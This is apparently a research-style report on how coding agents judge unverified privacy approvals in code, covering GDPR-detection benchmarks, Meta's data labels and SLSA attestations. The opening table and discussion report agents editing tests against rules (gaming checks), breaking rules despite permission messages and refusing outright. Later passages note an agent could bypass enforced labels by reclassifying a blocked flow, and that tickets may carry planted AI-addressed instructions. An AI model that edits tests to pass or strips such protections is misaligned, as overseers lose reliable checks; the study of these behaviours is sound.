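| What the agent learned | Rules and tools | Fable 5.1 | Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Strict, limited | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| | Strict, full | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| | Benchmark, limited | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Another agent edited the test without penalty | Strict, limited | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
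| | Strict, full | 7 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| | Benchmark, limited | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Another agent's edit was blocked | Strict, limited | 6 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 6 |
| | Strict, full | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| | Benchmark, limited | 4 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| It had permission to edit the test | Strict, limited | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| | Strict, full | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
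| | Benchmark, limited | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |

Each group has only two to seven episodes. Sol made no edits in seven permission episodes with limited tools and two edits in seven with full tools. If the tools made no difference, both edits would still fall in the same group 46% of the time. The evidence that the permission message had an effect is a little stronger. If it had none, all three edits would fall among the episodes with the message less than 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the episodes as independent, although they reused the same seven tasks.

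The low escalation counts under the benchmark's wording also need careful interpretation, because that wording told agents to stop if they found a faulty test. An agent that stopped without contacting anyone was following its instructions. Fable escalated in all 53 episodes under the strict rules, which suggests that it escalated less under the benchmark's wording because of the wording, not because it was less careful. Gemini rarely escalated after the permission message, but under the strict rules it refused outright in seven of nine such episodes.

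Sol did not escalate in any of its 18 episodes with the permission message, though it broke the rule in only two. For a legal sign-off, leaving the code alone would not be enough, because someone who can open the ticket still needs to know that the sign-off is in question. In one episode, Sol searched the project's GitHub history for more evidence before deciding what to do.

The agents had an obvious reason to doubt the permission message, because it conflicted with a rule they could read. The comment above the phone-number function doesn't conflict with anything the agent has been told, so agents would probably question it less often than they questioned the message in these tests.

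Doubts about an approval can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that summaries and memory notes often omit that an authorisation was unverified. The first agent might write that it could not open PRIV-4821, but the next, working from a summary, might read only that the privacy team had approved the function.

### Can models recognise a privacy violation in code?

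A coding agent would need the comment less if it could judge for itself whether the code broke the law. Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested this in *GDPR-Bench-Android*, using 1,951 GDPR violations that annotators had marked in 15 open-source repositories. They compared eight language models with a rule-based program, a model that could retrieve similar examples, and a simple agent that used GPT-4o to search code and look up the law.

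Accuracy was much lower on whole files than on the offending lines alone. When given only those lines, the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, correctly named a violated article with its first answer 62% of the time. When given a whole file, the best method, the agent, did so 17% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% on lines and 6% on files. In real work nobody shows a coding agent the offending line, so the file scores are more relevant to the phone-number function.

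Naming every article that a piece of code violated was even harder. The best F1 score, which accounts for both wrong answers and missed ones, was under 6 out of 100 when averaged across articles.

Ran and colleagues describe several types of error:

- Language models confused related articles, such as Article 5 on general principles and Article 6 on the legal basis for using data.
- They missed violations without obvious keywords, such as a failure to record consent before another part of the program used the data.
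- The agent's simple search could miss disguised function calls, leading it to conclude that the code complied.
- The model that retrieved examples sometimes got irrelevant or conflicting ones.
- The rule-based program could not recognise misleading consent text.

The missed violations without obvious keywords are the most worrying for the phone-number function, because its code looks ordinary.

The benchmark has serious weaknesses. More than half of the violations come from one remote-access spyware project, which poorly represents an ordinary company's code. Every item is a violation, so the scores don't measure how often a model would object to lawful code. Article 6 accounts for 23% of the violations, and a program that always answered "Article 6" might well have beaten the best file score.

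Some of the labels are also doubtful. One sample record lists a failure to document camera access under Article 32, which concerns security, although the GDPR's record-keeping rule is in Article 30. Another labels opening the camera as unlawful because the code does not check for a legal basis at that point. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis could miss a consent form elsewhere in the program. Some apparent model errors may therefore be disagreements with doubtful labels.

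Agents might still help despite the low scores. A model that named Article 5 when the label was Article 6 would have failed the item, but it would still have alerted a developer to the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) tested six models of a similar age against three other privacy laws, including Brazil's and Canada's, and found their performance varied by country and by the amount of code.

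### What carries over to a legal approval

The biggest difference is that a model can usually check a security claim against the code, while the record of a legal approval is normally kept outside it. Liu and Gao's separate check worked because the model could determine whether most of the claims were true from the function it was given. From the phone-number function, a model could determine where the numbers come from, but not whether a lawyer approved using them for advertising.

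Their checking step allowed for this. The model could answer that the code neither confirmed nor refuted a claim, and the audit then labeled the claim unconfirmed. That would be the usual answer for a claim like "approved by Legal". Nobody seems to have tested whether a model stays cautious when most of the claims it reads are unconfirmed, or starts to ignore the label.

The security experiments also differ from this case in that they offered only two answers, vulnerable or safe, one of which was correct. An agent that cannot open PRIV-4821 can also do the harmless part of its task and ask about the rest. Zhang's escalation counts are the closest measurement of that behaviour. They suggest that it varies greatly between models and depends on a few words in the instructions, so the rules that developers write for their agents could matter a great deal.

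Surrounding claims probably also influence models' uncertain judgements on legal and privacy questions, because the effect appeared in many models and several programming languages. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Models may have learned to treat these questions more cautiously than security ones, in which case they might question too many approvals instead of too few.

A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could ask agents to make the same routine edit to functions whose approval is current, outdated, invented or missing, and record whether each agent edits, asks or refuses. They could run each case with and without access to the tickets. Most of the approvals should be valid, as they presumably are in real companies, because otherwise an agent that challenged every comment would score very well.

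## Tools and rules that change what an agent can confirm

The comment "Privacy review approved, see PRIV-4821" is hard to check because nothing ties it to the code below it or to the people who approved that code. Some companies and open-source projects have added such ties, using labels that block forbidden data flows, tests that fail when code breaks a privacy rule, and signed records that attach an approval to one version of the code. With these, an agent can establish much more than it can from a comment about whether a review happened, whether its record is authentic, and which code it covers, but judging whether the review was sound still depends on people.

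### Labels that block data

Meta (2024) describes Policy Zones, part of its Privacy Aware Infrastructure programme, which lets engineers label data where the company collects or stores it. Each label has rules about what the data may be used for, and the system enforces them by checking where programs send the data after reading it. According to Meta, engineers previously relied on "if" statements and access lists, which they had to audit repeatedly as the code changed.

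Suppose the company in the phone-number example had a similar system and labelled its two-factor numbers as usable only for account security. It would introduce the label in stages:

1. The system starts in logging mode, where it records forbidden flows but lets them continue. It would record that the function sends labelled numbers to the audience matcher.
2. Engineers deal with each recorded flow. They label the destination if the use is allowed, block the flow if it isn't, or "reclassify" it if the labelled data does not really go any further.
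3. Engineers switch on enforcement. The system then blocks any forbidden flow that remains, and any that later code creates.

If enforcement had been on in June 2023, when the second engineer switched the function to the general table, the function would probably have failed the first time it tried to send a two-factor number. Enforcement answers the coverage question much better than a comment does, because the system tests the code each time it runs.

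Meta (2025) describes how this works in its data warehouse. One program reads each database query to work out which tables it uses and where the results go. Another compares the labels with the query's purpose and issues a cryptographically signed token, which the storage system uses in a final check before giving access. The system controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and checks users' consent trillions of times an hour.

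These figures show that a very large company can enforce labels in practice, but they measure how much data the system handles, not how often a label is wrong. A complex requirement can also take hundreds or thousands of engineers to implement and audit.

Meta restricts who may create a label, attach it to data or remove it. A label is therefore better evidence of an authorised decision than a comment, which any engineer can type. But an agent that finds a label in the code doesn't have the whole rule, because Meta keeps the permitted purposes in a separate central configuration. The agent would also need to know whether the system is enforcing the label or only logging violations.

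The system has trouble following data through some programs that are not database queries, so Meta keeps the data for these programs separate instead. Meta also relies heavily on automatic classifiers to find the data that needs a label. If a classifier missed the two-factor numbers and no engineer noticed, the function would run without any warning. In the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists translating high-level privacy restrictions into code among the challenges. If someone translated a lawyer's condition wrongly, the system would enforce the wrong rule.

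Enforced labels create a new risk with coding agents. An agent told to repair a blocked job could get it running by reclassifying the flow, which would remove the protection that blocked it. Meta controls reclassification through separate safeguards, including review by human experts in some cases. Any company that gives agents access to such a system needs a similar restriction.

### Tests that look for privacy faults

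Meta also uses a language model to write privacy tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH). ACH starts from a description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. The model puts a similar fault into a copy of some code, judges whether the copy behaves differently, and writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the copy. ACH runs the test to confirm this, and an engineer then reviews it like any other change.

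In late 2024 the researchers applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android software. It produced 571 tests for faults that no existing test caught. Almost half of them ran no additional lines of code, so a company that judged tests only by how many lines they ran would have discarded those.

Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%. They rated 175 for relevance to privacy and judged 15 definitely relevant and 48 possibly relevant (36% combined). Many of the others were useful for different reasons, such as covering an unusual case. An agent should read what a test checks before citing it as evidence about privacy, even if a privacy tool generated the test.

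Foster and colleagues checked 381 altered classes by hand and found that in 93 of them Llama 3.1 had only added comments, for example one announcing a bug, and had left the executable code alone. Such comments could cause the same model to misjudge whether the behaviour had changed, and it recognised only 47% of the harmless alterations. When ordinary software first removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, the combined method recognised 96%. This is a rare example from real compliance work of a model relying on a comment over the code, though Llama 3.1 is well behind current models.

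The tests also have to pass on the existing code, so they can't expose a problem that is already there. A test from March 2021 that failed if the function sent a two-factor number could have caught the June 2023 change. ACH could not produce that test today because the function already sends those numbers. The test would fail, and ACH would reject it.

Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) uses the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. For the phone-number function, the definition of correct behaviour would have to come from the lawyer's conditions. If she had written "no two-factor numbers" in the ticket, an engineer or agent could turn that into a test in a few minutes, and every later agent could run it.

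### Required approvals and code owners

Platforms such as GitHub let a company protect a branch so that nobody can merge a change into it without someone else's approval. The company can also assign the phone-number function to the privacy team in a CODEOWNERS file and require that team's approval for every change to it. With that rule in place, the second engineer could not have merged the June 2023 change without asking the privacy team.

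This protection depends heavily on how the company sets it up. On GitHub, approval from one listed owner is enough, so if the file names both the privacy team and the advertising engineers, the engineers can approve the change alone. GitHub can cancel old approvals when a developer adds new commits, but only if somebody turns that option on. The rule also applies to file paths, so another team could load two-factor numbers into the marketing table from a different file without having to ask the function's owners.

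An agent can read the CODEOWNERS file but can't tell from it whether the hosting platform requires approval from the owners it lists. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that required reviewers are a setting on the platform, which checks for their approval before accepting a change. The article describes gittuf, an open-source tool that moves this check into the repository. A project can require signatures from, say, two people in a named group for any change to a sensitive folder, and anyone with a copy of the repository can check that the signatures are there.

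Required approvals also reduce how much the agent has to settle by itself. If the privacy team must approve any edit to the function, the agent can prepare the speed-up and raise its doubts in the pull request, where they will reach someone with authority before the code goes live. The team may still approve without reading carefully, especially if it gets dozens of these requests a day.

### One attestation, field by field

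The most developed scheme for recording such controls is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security standards for producing software. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a "source track" that covers how organisations write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA attestations use in-toto, a common format for signed statements about software.

SLSA's *Source*, the specification for the track, includes a sample attestation. The table goes through its main fields.

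| Field | Value in the sample | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject digest | A Git commit identifier | The exact revision |
| Source references | The main branch and a release branch | Branches that pointed to this revision at the time |
| Resource address | A GitHub repository | Where the revision is |
| Verifier | The address of a verification service | Who issued the verdict |
| Time verified | A date and time | When the service checked |
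| Policy | The address of a policy | Which rules it applied |
| Verification result | PASSED | The revision met those rules |
| Verified levels | Source Level 3 | Which SLSA level it reached |

The signature is in an outer envelope. Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* explains that the signature authenticates the claim and exposes tampering, while the digest prevents anyone from reusing the claim for something else. If an agent trusts the verifier's key and the commit identifier matches, the agent knows that this verifier passed this exact revision.

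The word "PASSED" could easily mislead an agent looking for an approval. Level 3 means the platform continuously enforced whatever controls the organisation chose, which need not include review. SLSA requires a second person's review only at Level 4. The sample names the verifier but no reviewer, so it doesn't show who, if anyone, approved the code.

At SLSA Level 4, two authorised people must agree to the final revision of each change, including any edits made during review. Organisations may exempt trusted automation, such as a bot that updates components. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but does not mention privacy law.

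To find out who approved a revision, an agent needs a more detailed record. SLSA leaves the format of these records to each platform. The tool autogov, which records pull-request approvals, defines its own format because, according to its documentation, there is no standard in-toto or SLSA format for source review. An authorisation in gittuf identifies the branch, the revision before the change and the complete set of files after it. If the privacy lawyer had signed one for the March 2021 change, anyone with her public key could confirm that the authorisation was signed with her key. The authorisation would not match the June 2023 change, which produced different files.

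Commercial products record similar details. JFrog's *View GitHub PR Merge Evidence* lists the approvers, the person who merged the change, and warnings about stale approvals. According to JFrog's *GitHub Integration for PR Merge Evidence*, the product signs this record and attaches it to the released version, but collecting it does not block the release. An agent should therefore read the warnings and not treat a signed record as a pass.

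A record of this kind can prove who approved which revision, but not that the lawyer understood the function, that the engineer described the source of the numbers correctly, or that the advertising use was lawful. If there was a mistake, the signature makes it easier to find the person to ask.

Companies could extend these formats to legal review. SLSA lets an organisation add its own properties to an attestation, and a company might define one called ORG_SOURCE_INTERNAL_PRIVACY_REVIEWED. The company decides what that property means, so an agent would still need its definition. An organisation that adopts SLSA makes no claims about earlier revisions, and the platform has to create the detailed evidence at the time of each change, so nobody could now produce a proper SLSA record for the comment from March 2021.

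### Connecting agents to the ticket system

A connector is a program that lets an agent search another system and read its contents. Many use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. With a connector to the company's tracker, the agent could read the description, comments and status of PRIV-4821.

Many connectors give an agent the permissions of the person who set them up. An agent working for an advertising engineer may therefore be unable to open a ticket restricted to the legal department, while the same agent working for a privacy lawyer could. The agent should report whose access it used.

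A connector also brings in text that anyone with access to the ticket may have written. A comment reading "approved for all advertising" might come from the lawyer or the engineer who wanted to launch. The agent should check who wrote it and, if the tracker keeps a history, who changed the status. It should also ignore any instructions in the ticket addressed to AI systems, since an attacker could have put them there.

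Better-structured tickets would help as much as better connectors. If a ticket had separate fields for the approver, the data source, the permitted use, the conditions and the approved commit, an agent could compare most of them with the code in seconds. If the ticket is instead a long discussion that ends in "looks fine to me", the agent has to guess what the reviewer meant.

### What "reviewed" means when software does the reviewing

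Even a complete and genuine ticket may not show that a person considered the product. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025) reported on internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. People had previously done almost all of them. Under the new process, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" that identified risks and set requirements. The team would then verify that it had met those requirements before launch. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

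Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people. In an interview covered in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance, a system applies them, and issues the rules do not cover go to a person.

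Both accounts can be right. If people at Meta write a rule that security phone numbers may not go to advertisers, software that applies the rule isn't deciding the company's policy. But it's possible that nobody at Meta looks at a particular function before it launches. Sherman's reply is reassuring about who sets the rules, but much less reassuring about who would notice an inaccurate description of the product in a questionnaire.

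Meta has since reduced its risk staff. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported cuts in October 2025. *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* (Radical Compliance) put the number at more than 100 and quoted an internal memo describing a move away from "bespoke, manual reviews".

The company's most recent description comes from Protti (2026), its chief privacy officer for products, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. Protti writes that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new or important problems. AI also fills in parts of the paperwork and scans product proposals for possible problems. Protti says Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Even 20,000 would mean about 80 every working day, so how long an expert spends on each one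 matters a great deal. Protti does not say how long that is, or how often the expert changes the result.

The privacy group EPIC opposes the change. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can only repeat patterns from earlier assessments, so it will miss new risks and copy Meta's past tolerance for harmful products. The claim that AI can only repeat patterns is too strong, because a model can apply a general rule to a combination of features that no earlier review considered. The claim about tolerance is more convincing, because a system trained on Meta's past approvals would probably learn that tolerance along with the company's expertise. Rules written by people, as Sherman describes, would avoid some of this problem, but those people could write the same tolerance into the rules.

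EPIC has also complained to the FTC about Meta's plan to use people's conversations with its chatbots for advertising. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising Practice* (2025), which 36 organisations signed, asks the FTC to confirm publicly whether it has reviewed Meta's risk assessments for the plan. The letter does not challenge automated reviews, but an answer would show whether the FTC looks at the assessments when a sensitive use of data is about to begin. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta's lawyer argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the 2020 settlement. The outcome of that dispute could affect who gets to ask such questions.

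At a company with this kind of process, a ticket marked "reviewed" could mean at least three things: a privacy expert examined the product, an expert checked a model's first pass, or software applied standard rules to a team's answers. All three could be authentic if the company authorised the process, but they provide different amounts of evidence that the judgement was sound, so the record should name the process as well as the result.

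Automation could also make reviews more circular. A coding agent might write the function and fill in the questionnaire, and a similar model might then approve it. If both were wrong about where the phone numbers came from, a later agent that relied on the approval would repeat the error. But software can repeat a review whenever the code changes, which no privacy lawyer has time to do. An automated review that ran again in June 2023 and compared the questionnaire with the code might well have caught the new source of numbers, so it would be a better safeguard than a careful human review done only once.

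### Rules written for agents

Some organisations have written rules about which approvals an agent may give or rely on. One of the clearest is the Linux kernel's ban on Signed-off-by lines from AI agents. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only a human can legally make that certification. It's FOSS notes that AI-assisted contributions should carry a separate "Assisted-by" tag. The original format named the agent, the model version and any special tools, but a July patch in the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* (2026) proposed a simpler format.

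Companies could adopt the same division for privacy approvals. An agent could write "Assisted-by" or describe what it tested, but it should never write "Privacy review approved" unless it is copying a decision it can link to. Otherwise, the next agent would find a claim of approval that it can't trace to a decision.

AI developers have also published rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that if another AI agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave approval, not as the approval itself. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other available information, especially if the action could be harmful or irreversible. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so models should treat instructions in them as information.

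Both documents support treating the comment above the phone-number function as a report, but they offer less guidance on how far to believe it. The comment doesn't order the agent to do anything, so an agent could follow every rule about untrusted instructions and still accept a false claim that the privacy team had approved the function. Anthropic's advice to check consequential approvals is more relevant, but to apply it the agent has to recognise that a request to speed up some code involves such an approval.

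### What the agent should tell its user

In the phone-number example, the agent should start with the quick checks. It can look for the ticket, read the function's history, trace the source of the numbers, and run any privacy tests. If the company has enforced labels or signed approvals, it should check those too. It can then write the faster version without changing which numbers the function sends, and open a pull request for a person to merge.

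The description of the pull request could read:

> This change looks up phone numbers in batches. In tests with made-up records, it sent the same numbers as the old version. I kept the check on where each number came from because it may enforce a privacy condition. I couldn't open PRIV-4821, so I don't know what the privacy team approved. The function began reading the general contacts table in June 2023, two years after the approval comment, and that table includes numbers from two-factor login. Before merging, could you ask the privacy team whether the approval covers those two-factor numbers? The engineer who made the 2023 change may also know.

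This tells the user what the agent checked, what it could not check and who could confirm the rest. It does not call the function compliant or unlawful, since the agent has not established either. It is specific enough for the privacy team to answer without reading the code.

The agent should ask before merging even though the new version sends the same numbers, because faster matching could extend an unauthorised use. It has a stronger reason to ask if the user wants to add a data source, send the numbers to another company or delete the origin check. It should then get an answer before writing the change, because the new use may need its own review even if PRIV-4821 was valid.

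If the agent had found no change in the source of the numbers and no other warning sign, it would only need to say, "I did not verify the privacy approval cited above this function," and could then continue the work as usual.

### How many questions are too many?

With the made-up rates from the earlier Bayes calculation, an agent that asked the privacy team about all 585 functions with an approval comment would find all 15 unauthorised uses, at 39 questions for each. If it asked only when the source of the data had changed, it would find six of the 15 with about 17 questions in total. At ten minutes per answer, the first policy would take almost 98 hours of the team's time and the second less than three.

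The second policy would miss nine unauthorised uses among the other 568 functions, or about one in 63. In a simple comparison of harm and burden, asking about those functions is worthwhile only if the harm from extending an unauthorised use is more than 63 times the burden of a question. That could easily be true for a function that handles millions of security phone numbers, given that Twitter's penalty alone was $150 million.

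A privacy team that receives 585 nearly identical questions will probably start approving them without reading, and may then miss the six that matter most. The agent should stop work to ask a question only when sensitive data is involved and there is a specific warning sign, and it should mention other unverified approvals in the pull request. For very sensitive functions, the company could have someone check the approvals in one batch instead of waiting for agents to ask about each one.

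Anthropic's constitution advises Claude to look for ways to avoid delays when it is waiting for an answer on a long task, such as making its choices reversible and continuing with other work. An agent running overnight could leave the phone-number change unmerged and move on to the next task.

The company can also avoid asking the privacy team the same question twice. Once the team replies, somebody should replace "Privacy review approved, see PRIV-4821" with a comment that gives the permitted source of the numbers, the permitted use, the date and the approved commit. An agent can draft that comment, but a person who has seen the team's reply should confirm it.
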